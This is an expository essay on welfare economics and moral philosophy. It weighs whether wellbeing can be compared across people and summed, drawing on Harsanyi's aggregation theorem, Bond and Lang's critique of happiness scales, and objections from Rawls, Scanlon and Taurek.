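In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so the comparison has no place in economic science. He later illustrated the point with a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he believed himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness. But he regarded this as an ethical assumption, and he didn't see how to prove the Brahmin wrong.

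His view was very influential. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists came to use "utility" to mean preferences instead of happiness, and effectively gave up on measuring or comparing feelings until the 1970s.

John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people constantly compare each other's wellbeing, as when they decide who gets the last seat or which child needs more attention, and that they have a reasonable basis for doing so. He argued that if two people have similar bodies and backgrounds and behave alike in every observable way, there is no good reason to suppose that one of them secretly feels everything ten times as strongly. This seems right, and it is a good answer to the Brahmin, but it helps less with people who differ observably, such as an infant and an adult, or a stoic and a complainer.

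Sen showed that comparisons needn't be exact to be useful. His example was the emperor Nero, who supposedly burned Rome for his own pleasure. We can conclude that the fire reduced total welfare without knowing exactly how to weigh Nero's enjoyment against the other Romans' suffering, as long as the total falls under every remotely credible weighting. Under what Sen called *partial comparability*, one option ranks above another if its weighted sum is higher for every set of weights in some range. If the order depends on which of those weights are used, the two options stay unranked.

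Among the five people, the gains from moving to B add up to 8 points, and the fifth person loses 5. B therefore has the higher total as long as one of the fifth person's points is worth less than 1.6 of anybody else's. Someone confident that the true figure is between 0.8 and 1.3 can say that B has the higher total without knowing the exact figure, but someone who thinks it might be 2 can't. *A Happy Probability* (2024) takes a similar approach to survey answers. It treats the question of whether they are ordinal or cardinal as too narrow and examines how close to cardinal they are.

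### Bond and Lang's objection to happiness averages

Happiness surveys give everyone the same question and the same list of answers, and the analyst assumes that people who give the same answer are about equally happy. One worry is that people use the answers differently. Bond and Lang (2019) raise a more basic problem in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, arguing that the answers don't show which of two groups is happier on average even if everyone uses them in the same way.

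Bond and Lang (2018) present the evidence in a separate empirical paper. One case is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered some families in poor public housing a voucher to move to an area with less poverty. Researchers later asked participants how happy they were and compared those who had moved with similar people who hadn't been offered a voucher.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
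|---|---|---|---|
| No voucher | 28.8% | 47.0% | 24.2% |
| Moved with a voucher | 17.4% | 56.4% | 26.2% |

The movers look happier because fewer of them chose the bottom answer and more chose the top one. But "very happy" has no upper limit. If the very happy people in the group without vouchers were far happier than the very happy movers, that group could still have the higher average. Bond and Lang suggest this could happen if most people gained from moving, but a few had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood and couldn't replace what they had there.

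A three-point scale rules out this kind of possibility only if nobody in the happier group chooses the bottom answer, nobody in the other group chooses the top one, and the shares choosing each answer also meet certain conditions. Real surveys almost never meet these requirements. Of the dozens of countries in the World Values Survey, Malaysia was the only one where people didn't use all four answers. None of its 1,300 respondents said they were "not at all happy".

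Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Bond and Lang show that this isn't enough unless the curves are equally wide. Suppose happiness *h* has mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The quantity *e^(ch)*, where *c* is any positive number, puts people in exactly the same order as *h*, so it fits the survey answers just as well. But it stretches the top of the scale, and its mean is

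*exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)*.

Because the variance appears in this formula, a large enough *c* always puts the more varied group ahead. If group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the higher variance, the ranking reverses at

*c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)*.

For British men, the bell-curve estimates give married men a mean of 5.395 and a variance of 4.970, and single men a mean of 5.264 and a variance of 5.788. The formula gives a *c* of about 0.32. Above that value, single men are happier on average, and the implied distribution of their happiness is still less skewed than that of incomes in the United States. If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, stretching the bottom of the scale also reverses the ranking.

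Bond and Lang reversed nine well-known findings in this way, though some took much more stretching than others.

| Finding under the bell-curve assumption | What stretching the scale does |
|---|---|
| Married British men are happier than single men | Reverses with a modest stretch of the top |
| A point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation | Both do equal harm after a mild stretch of the top |
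| Nigeria is 5th of 59 countries | Nigeria is 1st if the top is stretched far enough, last if the bottom is |
| American women's happiness fell relative to men's from 1972 to 2006 | Loses statistical significance with a mild stretch of the bottom, reverses only with an extreme one |
| British people are less happy in years when they are disabled | Reverses only if happiness is far more lopsided than American wealth |

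The other four concern the effect of children, the dip in happiness in middle age, the housing vouchers, and the *Easterlin paradox*, the observation that Americans haven't become happier as the country has grown richer. Some results change little. Iraq ranks last if happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, and it stays in the bottom ten however the scale is stretched. Bond and Lang also find it easy to believe that disability lowers average happiness on a broad range of scales.

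### Can a reversal hide inside one answer?

The replies to Bond and Lang distinguish two ways of reversing a result. One is to change the assumed spacing between the answers, for example so that "very happy" is much further from "pretty happy" than "pretty happy" is from "not too happy". The other is to assume that people who give the same answer differ greatly in how happy they are.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give an exact test of whether respacing the answers could reverse a result. For each answer except the highest, the test uses the share of people who chose that answer or a lower one. If a change moves all these shares in the same direction, no respacing can reverse its effect on the average. The housing voucher result passes because the share at the bottom fell from 28.8% to 17.4% and the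 share in the bottom two answers fell from 75.8% to 73.8%. Reversing it would mean relying entirely on differences among people who gave the same answer, which the survey didn't record. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative.

The direction of the happiness trend behind the Easterlin paradox depends on how the survey answers are spaced. As the United States grew richer, fewer people said they were "not too happy", but fewer also said they were "very happy". If the three answers are equally spaced, average happiness fell. It rose if the step from "not too happy" to the middle answer is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from the middle answer to "very happy", which isn't absurd. However, no spacing produces a statistically significant rise.

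There is some direct evidence on how wellbeing differs among people who give the same answer. Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur later asked people for their life satisfaction on both the usual scale and a continuous one, and the results were nearly identical. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use the time people take to respond. Someone far above the line between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should choose quickly, and someone close to it should hesitate. They confirmed this pattern in an online experiment, so response times can give some idea of how happy people in the top category are. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out more generally what response times can reveal, including about the intensity of preferences. Response time is a noisy measure, since a slow answer can also come from a slow reader, but it provides information that Bond and Lang's argument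 does not use.

Another response is to compare medians instead of means. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's happiness doesn't change who is in the middle, so the group with the happier median still has the higher median afterward. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) points out that the mean and median are equal under a bell curve, so researchers can reinterpret many of their published rankings of means as rankings of medians. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) found, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, that the Easterlin paradox holds for the median American.

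This lets a good deal of published research stand, but it gives up an advantage of the average, which everyone's gains and losses affect.

### How evenly do people space the numbers?

With longer scales, the stretching in Bond and Lang's argument becomes hard to believe. Kaiser and Vendrik use a scale from 0 to 10 with *c* equal to 1, which is less stretching than most of the reversals in their German data would need. Even so, the step from 0 to 1 is worth 1.72 units of happiness and the step from 9 to 10 is worth 13,923. Few people who move from 9 to 10 would say their happiness had increased over 8,000 times as much as that of someone who moved from 0 to 1. In the German data, reversals were impossible or implausible for almost every variable of interest.

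People's behaviour also suggests that the steps on a rating scale are fairly even. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested whether people's ratings of their job, home, relationship or health predicted what they did next, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for decades. Lower ratings went with more resignations, moves, break-ups and hospital visits, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Among people who rated their job 6 out of 7, the chance of quitting was about 10%, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

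This is good evidence that the ratings reflect something real, but weaker evidence that each step on the scale is the same size. The tendency to quit might not rise evenly with unhappiness, and if the ratings don't either, the two curves can combine into a straight line. Kaiser also cautioned, in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, that the result might not hold in poorer countries.

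The most thorough study so far is Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They gave 1,127 people in Britain and the United States sliders, one for each number on a life-satisfaction scale, and asked them to place the sliders as far apart as the numbers had felt when they rated their satisfaction. The sliders started in random positions so the layout wouldn't influence the answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur then scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale where a single step covers the whole range.

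The average score was about 0.17 among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, and roughly a third of respondents wanted exactly equal steps. Asking people to describe their own use of a scale is a little artificial, so Kaiser and Lepinteur also tried other methods. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which produced a score of 0.14.

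They then rechecked 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. If any increasing relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. If relabellings can be no more uneven than the averages from the slider study, about 25% can. Most of these estimates are for control variables and do not appear in the papers. The statistically significant estimates that the papers' conclusions rest on almost never change sign under a plausible relabelling.

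So research that asks only whether something raises or lowers average wellbeing is more reliable than Bond and Lang's title suggests. Estimates of how large the effects are, however, are much less reliable. This finding is more convincing because Kaiser has written much of the defence of these scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur use data on 1.2 million Americans to estimate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. For someone on the median income of $54,000, they estimate about $226,000 a year if the steps on the scale are equal. If the steps are unequal to a plausible degree, the estimate can be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

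A policy choice often depends on the size of differences in wellbeing, and relabelling 6 as 7 was enough to make A beat B. If the adjustment is spread evenly over the steps between 1 and 8, this relabelling scores about 0.09 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, half the unevenness they found in the average respondent. The Treasury's valuation of life satisfaction also assumes equal steps, so it has the same weakness.

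### Differences between people's scales

The dispute over surveys has so far assumed that people share a scale, even if its steps are uneven. Bond and Lang tested this assumption where their data allowed and rejected it every time. Their test isn't conclusive, because it still relied on a version of the bell curve, but the estimated differences in how people use the scale are large. Three of the five happiest countries in their bell-curve ranking were among the ten where people needed the least happiness to call themselves "very happy". Disabled people in Britain also appeared to have lower standards for reporting satisfaction. If so, some of what looks like adaptation to disability is a change in how people use the scale.

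Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to measure and correct for differences in how people use rating scales. They ask calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everybody, so that any variation in the ratings comes from scale use. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences that correlated with demographic characteristics. Averaging over a large sample won't remove these differences when the groups being compared have different demographics.

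Their model gives each person a "shifter", for where they centre their answers, and a "stretcher", for how widely they spread them. These correspond to the constant *aᵢ* and the multiplier *bᵢ* in Sen's framework. If the same five people live under either A or B, a generous rater adds the same amount to both totals, so shifters cancel out, but stretchers don't. Comparing the average in Finland with the average in another country is harder, because the raters are different people and their shifters don't cancel. An average is therefore more reliable for comparing two policies for one population than for ranking countries.

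The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), a public evaluation of the working paper, reports high praise from both reviewers, Kaiser and Alberto Prati, but treats the paper as an interim version that will be revised. Kaiser and Prati have also worked together on a simpler approach. Their *Why you should measure subjective changes* (2025) recommends asking people directly how much their satisfaction has changed. They found that the answers were more sensitive to life events than the difference between two separate ratings, and tracked changes in objective benefits more accurately. A question about change also avoids the shifter, since people don't have to say where they are on the scale, but the stretcher remains because "much better" may stand for a larger gain in one person's life than in another's.

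Calibration questions can correct for people who stretch the scale only if people use it the same way to rate their own lives, and only if the same corrected score represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. The Brahmin in Robbins's story could answer every calibration question as his neighbours did and still insist that each of his points represented ten times as much wellbeing as one of theirs. Harsanyi's reply, that nobody has any reason to believe the Brahmin, is still the best one.

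## What is the strongest argument for adding up or averaging?

The strongest argument for adding up or averaging comes from John Harsanyi, the economist who answered Robbins's doubts about comparing people. Earlier utilitarians had mostly taken adding for granted. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum everyone's good and bad without saying why, and that John Stuart Mill was hardly explicit that he was summing at all. Harsanyi offered two arguments, one in 1953 and one in 1955, and both start from how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain.

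### The impartial observer

If a poor person recommends an income distribution that favours the poor, others can't tell whether the motive is fairness or self-interest. Harsanyi's remedy was to imagine someone who doesn't know which position they will occupy and has an equal chance of occupying each one.

For the five people in the running example, policy A gives this observer a guaranteed score of 6. Policy B gives a four-in-five chance of 8 and a one-in-five chance of 1, for an average of 6.6. If the scores are utilities that predict choices between gambles, the observer chooses B. With *n* people, the observer has a 1/*n* chance of ending up with each person's utility, so an option's expected utility for the observer is the population's average utility.

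In the mature version of the argument, the observer imagines having each person's tastes as well as their income. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can do this. Alice can imagine some of what it was like to be Cleopatra, but probably not all of it, and an observer with no preferences of their own is hardly a particular person any more. The assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone is also questionable. Harsanyi justified it by the principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. A defender could instead assume equal chances because people matter equally, but the equality would then be a moral premise that depends little on the observer's ignorance. John Rawls objected that a person in this position shouldn't gamble at all, an argument the next section discusses.

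### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument is about the ranking of *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It does not involve an imaginary observer, and it assumes that the ranking meets four conditions, the axioms of *expected utility theory*.

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** The ranking contains no cycles. Together with completeness, this is the ordering condition from Arrow's theorem.
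- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two others doesn't change how those two compare. (Arrow's condition has the same name but is a different idea.)
- **Continuity.** If a first prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the first and third is better than the second, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any ranking with these properties fits a utility scale on which a prospect's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

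Harsanyi assumed that each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society's ranking does too. He added a unanimity condition: if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better for society. These premises imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights.

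*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Bob, and each one's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Let *W(a, b)* be society's utility when Ann is at *a* and Bob is at *b*, with *W(0, 0)* set at 0. The proof compares two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
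|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann at *a*, Bob at *b* | Both at 0 |
| Second toss | Ann at *a*, Bob at 0 | Ann at 0, Bob at *b* |

Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0 in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of *b* or 0. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by unanimity they are equally good for society. Since society's utility for a toss is the average over heads and tails,

*½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)*,

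and therefore *W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b)*. The value of helping both people is the value of helping Ann alone plus the value of helping Bob alone.

It remains to show that each part is proportional to the person's utility. Suppose *a* is 0.3. By the way Ann's scale works, being at 0.3 is exactly as good for her as a 30% chance of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Bob stays at 0 either way, so society must agree with Ann, and *W(0.3, 0)* is 0.3 times *W(1, 0)*. The same goes for any other number and for Bob. Writing *w₁* for *W(1, 0)* and *w₂* for *W(0, 1)* gives

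*W(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b*.

This version of the proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob. Harder proofs don't need that assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

### Where equal weights come from

The theorem allows *w₁* and *w₂* to differ. A society that gave Ann a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1 would satisfy every premise. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the individual scales so that the weights come out equal, which is always possible. Here, dividing all Bob's utilities by nine would give Ann and Bob a weight of 0.9 each. But as Mongin and Pivato note, nothing in the theorem justifies preferring those scales to any others.

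Equal treatment needs a further premise, *impartiality*: if two outcomes differ only in who is at which level of wellbeing, they are equally good. Let *u₁* and *u₂* be Ann's and Bob's utilities with the weights already multiplied in. Then for any two levels of wellbeing *p* and *q*, Ann at *p* and Bob at *q* must be as good as the reverse:

*u₁(p) + u₂(q) = u₁(q) + u₂(p)*.

Rearranging gives *u₁(q) − u₁(p) = u₂(q) − u₂(p)*, so moving from *p* to *q* counts the same whoever moves. The premise makes sense only if we can say when Ann and Bob are equally well off, so the argument depends on the comparisons between people discussed in the previous section.

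### What the theorem adds up

The numbers in Harsanyi's sum come from choices between gambles. Sen objected in the 1970s that the numbers may not measure wellbeing, and John Weymark formalized the objection in 1991. Even if the five people's 0 to 10 scores measure their wellbeing accurately, the theorem allows utility to be any increasing function of those scores, and the choice of function can change the result.

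| Utility is | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|
| the wellbeing score | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| its square root | 12.2 | 12.3 |
| its natural logarithm | 9.0 | 8.3 |

The second and third rows give more weight to gains at the bottom of the scale, a view called prioritarianism. Every row satisfies the theorem, but only the first adds up wellbeing. Sen therefore argued that Harsanyi had not shown that society should maximise total wellbeing. Harsanyi replied that anyone who evaluates policies by the sum of these utilities but won't call them welfare is engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

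Sen was right about the logic. One way to fill the gap is to add a premise that the philosopher John Broome calls *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, which says that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected wellbeing is higher. Utility must then rise in a straight line with wellbeing, and the first row of the table is correct. But it also follows that a person at 5 loses nothing by accepting an even chance of 0 or 10, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer indirect support. Given impartiality, the theorem requires the same attitude to risk for everybody, and neutrality is the natural candidate because it is symmetrical, though symmetry is a weak reason to gamble with someone's life.

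Greaves replies by comparing wellbeing to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't settle which. Similarly, she suggests, people who talked about wellbeing before the 1940s agreed on which lives were better but had no settled meaning for "twice as much better". If so, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning, under which adding up wellbeing is correct, and didn't confuse utility with some other quantity. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a related proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it is enough to vindicate Harsanyi.

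Even if Greaves is right, her reply does little to justify the averages that governments publish. Life-satisfaction scores aren't derived from comparisons of gambles. Harsanyi's theorem would support adding them up only if, for example, moving someone from 5 to an even chance of 4 or 6 made them neither better nor worse off. The surveys don't measure this, and the evidence that people space the numbers fairly evenly is about how satisfied they feel, not how good a gamble is for them.

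However this dispute ends, the theorem ties inequality to risk. Suppose one person can choose between a certain 6 and a gamble with a four-in-five chance of 8 and a one-in-five chance of 1. The gamble is better for someone whose utility follows the first or second row of the table and worse for someone whose utility follows the third, which matches how B ranks against A in each row. If the gamble is better for each individual, then B is better for the group, and someone who objects to B has to explain why the same odds are acceptable within a single life.

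### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against the assumption that society's ranking should obey the axioms. Suppose either Ann or Bob can have a single, indivisible dose of a medicine. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

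The total is 1 in every cell, so with equal weights the theorem implies that the two options are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was clearly better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". In Mark Machina's later example, a mother with one present and two children would rather toss a coin than give the present to either child outright.

Replacing expected utility theory with something weaker doesn't necessarily help. Suppose society is indifferent between Ann getting the medicine and Bob getting it. Then tossing a coin for it and giving it directly to Ann have equally good results, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Anyone who still prefers the toss must hold that one option can be better than another without having a better result however the coin lands. In practice, if tossing is better than simply giving Ann the medicine, then when Ann wins the toss, it seems that society should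 toss again instead of giving it to her. The obvious answer is that Bob has already had his chance, but this makes the history of the decision part of what matters.

Harsanyi first replied that society should be as rational as an individual, but Sen pointed out that this assumes what is in dispute. Harsanyi's second reply was that a "great lottery of life" has already determined who is Ann and who is Bob, so each has had a fair chance and a second lottery adds nothing. Grant, Kajii and colleagues point out that this reply assumes an impartial observer should be indifferent between a lottery over who they are and a lottery over what they get. They show that an observer who is indifferent must ignore fairness and arrives back at Harsanyi's formula. An observer who distinguishes the two kinds of lottery can prefer the toss.

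Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the table leaves out the harm of unfairness. If Bob has as good a claim as Ann but gets no chance, he is treated unfairly, which is bad for him. Suppose this lowers his wellbeing by 0.1. The direct gift then totals 0.9 and the toss still totals 1, so the toss is better under the theorem. The case for tossing again also disappears, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

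This is the best defence of the theorem, but if any awkward preference can be accommodated by adding something to the outcome, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, so we must first judge what it is rational to care about. The theorem also requires society to rank every prospect that can be built from the outcomes. One of these prospects would give Ann the medicine *by a fair toss* with certainty, and it is hard to say what that could mean.

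### When people disagree about the facts

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. People deciding on a trade treaty or a flood barrier usually disagree about them, and then Harsanyi's premises can contradict each other.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel, and −5 if he loses and dies. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so he values the duel at 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5, or 0.1, and prefers it to backing down. If society must favour whatever everyone involved prefers, it must favour the duel. But one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will total −4. A society that adds their utilities must therefore oppose the duel, whatever it believes about their marksmanship.

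Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this is a general problem. Suppose that two people and society each maximise expected utility by their own probabilities, that society respects unanimity, and that the two people agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects. If the two people's utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the reason with two possible states of the world. Society's expected utility has a term for each state, while the weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities has four terms, one for each person in each state. If the people share the same probabilities or the same utilities, the shared values factor out and the four terms reduce to two. If both differ, no choice of weights makes the two expressions equal for every prospect.

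Most writers blame the unanimity condition. Mongin (2016), in an essay he wrote in 1997, used the term *spurious unanimity* for cases like the duel, where people agree on what to do only because two disagreements cancel out. The duellists want opposite results and expect opposite results. Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply unanimity only to prospects for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Under this narrower condition, which excludes the duel, they prove that society's utility is a weighted combination of individual utilities, so what people want can still be added up. Society's probabilities are likewise a weighted combination of individual probabilities.

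Averaging what people believe works less well. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ann and Bob start with the same beliefs about three states of the world. Ann then learns that state 3 is false, and Bob learns that state 1 is false.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting belief | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Ann's belief afterwards | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Bob's belief afterwards | 0% | 4% | 96% |
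| Utility of option G to each | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Utility of option H to each | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Ann and Bob are both 96% sure that G will pay off, so even the restricted condition requires society to choose it. But their combined information leaves only state 2, where G is worth nothing. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this weakness as "complementary ignorance". *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives an alternative condition, under which society follows a unanimous preference only if one set of beliefs could justify it for everybody. This blocks the duel, because no single belief gives both men an 85% chance of winning, but it doesn't block G, because Ann and Bob's shared starting belief would justify choosing it.

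Harsanyi's argument is therefore about how good outcomes are for people. It gives no reason to add up their beliefs about which policy will produce those outcomes, though a poll of policy preferences combines both. Ann and Bob would do better to share what they know before anyone counts their votes.

### What a critic has to reject

If people agree on the probabilities and their utilities measure wellbeing, Harsanyi's premises give a short argument for policy B, even when everyone knows who will lose from it.

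1. Suppose the five people draw lots for who ends up at 1 under B. Each has an expected utility of 6.6, compared with 6 under A. The draw is better for all of them, so by unanimity it is better than A.
2. The five possible results of the draw differ only in who is at the bottom, so by impartiality they are equally good.
3. By independence, a draw between equally good results is exactly as good as any one of them. B, with the fifth person at the bottom, is therefore as good as the draw, and better than A.

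A critic of averaging who still prefers A has to reject at least one of the argument's assumptions. Few would reject impartiality, since that would mean the fifth person's wellbeing matters more simply because it is theirs.

Sen's option requires the critic to give up the least. If a likely rise from 6 to 8 isn't worth a one-in-five risk of ending up at 1, then the scores aren't utilities and the first step fails. The critic can keep all of Harsanyi's premises and add up something other than the raw scores. But this works only if the gamble is bad for each person taken separately. It doesn't help someone who thinks that the gamble is reasonable and that the inequality is still wrong.

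That critic could follow Diamond and reject the third step, arguing that drawing lots gives the fifth person a chance and simply choosing B does not. The draw can then be better than A even though B is worse than A. The drawback is that society no longer judges a lottery by how good its results are, unless it counts unfairness among the results, as Broome does.

The remaining option is to reject the first step because somebody will end up at 1 however the lots fall. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico take this kind of view, and want policymakers to care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". This critic must sometimes overrule everyone affected, even when they all agree on the odds. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one coin toss decides which of Ann and Bob gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81. Another decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each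 has an expected utility of 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A planner who judges final results by adding up the square roots of the utilities gets 12 from the first and 13 from the second, and so imposes the second against both their preferences.

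## What does a total or an average leave out about particular people?

A total or an average leaves out who gains and who loses. The calculation ranks policy B above policy A by setting the fifth person's loss against gains that all go to other people. Many philosophers think this is a moral mistake, not just missing detail. They appeal to the *separateness of persons*, the claim that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another, although it might make up for a loss to the same person.

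### From one life to a whole society

Going to the dentist hurts, but it makes sense if it prevents worse pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, uses this example to introduce an argument from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls thought that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society, inferring that harming some people makes sense if it prevents worse harm to others.

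1. A person can reasonably accept a loss in order to get a larger gain.
2. A society is related to its members as a person is related to the different times in their life.
3. A society can therefore reasonably accept a loss to one member in order to get a larger gain for others.

Rawls rejected treating trade-offs between people like trade-offs within one person's life. A dental patient has a reason to put up with pain because the same patient will have healthy teeth afterwards. If one person has the pain and another gets the healthy teeth, the first person doesn't have that reason. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

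This undermines one argument for adding up, but it doesn't show that adding up is wrong. Harsanyi's theorem reaches the same sum through unanimity instead. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in a passage quoted in *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005), replied that utilitarians have equal concern for everybody, meaning that they give equal weight to everyone's interests. He didn't think this confused one person with another. Rawls could agree about the equal weight, but he and Hare disagree about whether equally weighted interests can be added together.

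Robert Nozick also appealed to the separateness of persons in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that using one person for another's benefit doesn't respect "the fact that he is a separate person". But he used the idea to defend rights that would forbid much of the taxation needed for the institutions Rawls proposed, which favour the worst off. The separateness of persons therefore doesn't by itself determine what should replace adding up people's wellbeing.

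In a 1979 essay on equality, Thomas Nagel described two ways of treating people as equals. One, which he called "conglomerate", is to combine everyone's interests into one total. The other, which he called "separate", is to consider a choice from each person's point of view in turn. Nagel thought that both count everyone fully, and that a plausible morality would be influenced by both.

### The utility monster

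Nozick also imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gets far more wellbeing from any resource than anyone else does. Suppose a unit of food is worth one point to an ordinary person and ten points to the monster, however much the monster has already eaten. The total is highest when the monster gets all the food and everyone else starves. The Brahmin in Robbins's story in effect claimed to be a utility monster.

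The best reply is that nobody can really imagine such a creature. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that to outweigh millions of people, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as worth living as theirs. Our reaction to the case may therefore be weak evidence. Real people also tend to get less out of each extra pound or meal, so sharing these more equally tends to raise the total.

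But we can imagine a milder version of the problem. In 1973 Sen described a disabled person who gets half as much utility as somebody else from any given income. If utility rises with the logarithm of income and the two have £90 to share, total utility is highest when the disabled person gets £30 and the other gets £60. The person who was already worse off gets less money because of the disability.

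### Comparing complaints one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known case against adding up small benefits in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him very painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will end in an hour, and his injuries won't get worse if he waits.

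Suppose Jones's hour of shocks is a million times as bad as one viewer missing fifteen minutes of football. Adding up the harms favours rescuing him at once if 900,000 people are watching, but leaving him there if 1.1 million are. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him immediately however many people are watching.

In Scanlon's theory, an action is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody, and people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. The viewers can't pool their complaints, because no viewer suffers the pooled loss. So the station has to compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's, one at a time, and his is always much stronger.

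The test favours policy A for the five people. The fifth person can complain that B would take away five points and leave them at 1. Each of the other four can complain only that A would leave them at 6 instead of 8. The test would still favour A if B raised a million people from 6 to 8 instead of four. It differs from maximin because, as Voorhoeve (2015) points out in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, somebody moderately well off can have a stronger claim to a large gain than somebody worse off has to a small one.

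Comparing complaints strictly in pairs ignores numbers even when the harms are nearly equal. If the choice is between one person losing 5 points and a million others each losing 4.9, all from the same starting level, the test protects the one person. Scanlon himself left open the possibility of adding up harms nearly as serious as the largest one.

### Saving five people or one

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, refused to add up different people's losses, even when everyone faces the same harm. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin, even if there were fifty people instead of five.

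Taurek's main argument starts from a case where the drug belongs to David. David does nothing wrong by using it to save himself, and the five would be murderers if they took it by force. If David may choose his own survival, Taurek argues, someone else who owns the drug may choose it on his behalf. If David is told that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask for whom they are worse. They would be worse for each of the five but not for David, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his.

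Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David is permitted to favour *himself*. Most of us think we may save our own arm instead of a stranger's life. It doesn't follow that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, though Taurek accepts that it does. Parfit also argued that fifty headaches can together involve more suffering than one migraine, and that the total is about the same whether one person has all fifty or fifty people have one each. He rejected the charge that saving the five shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

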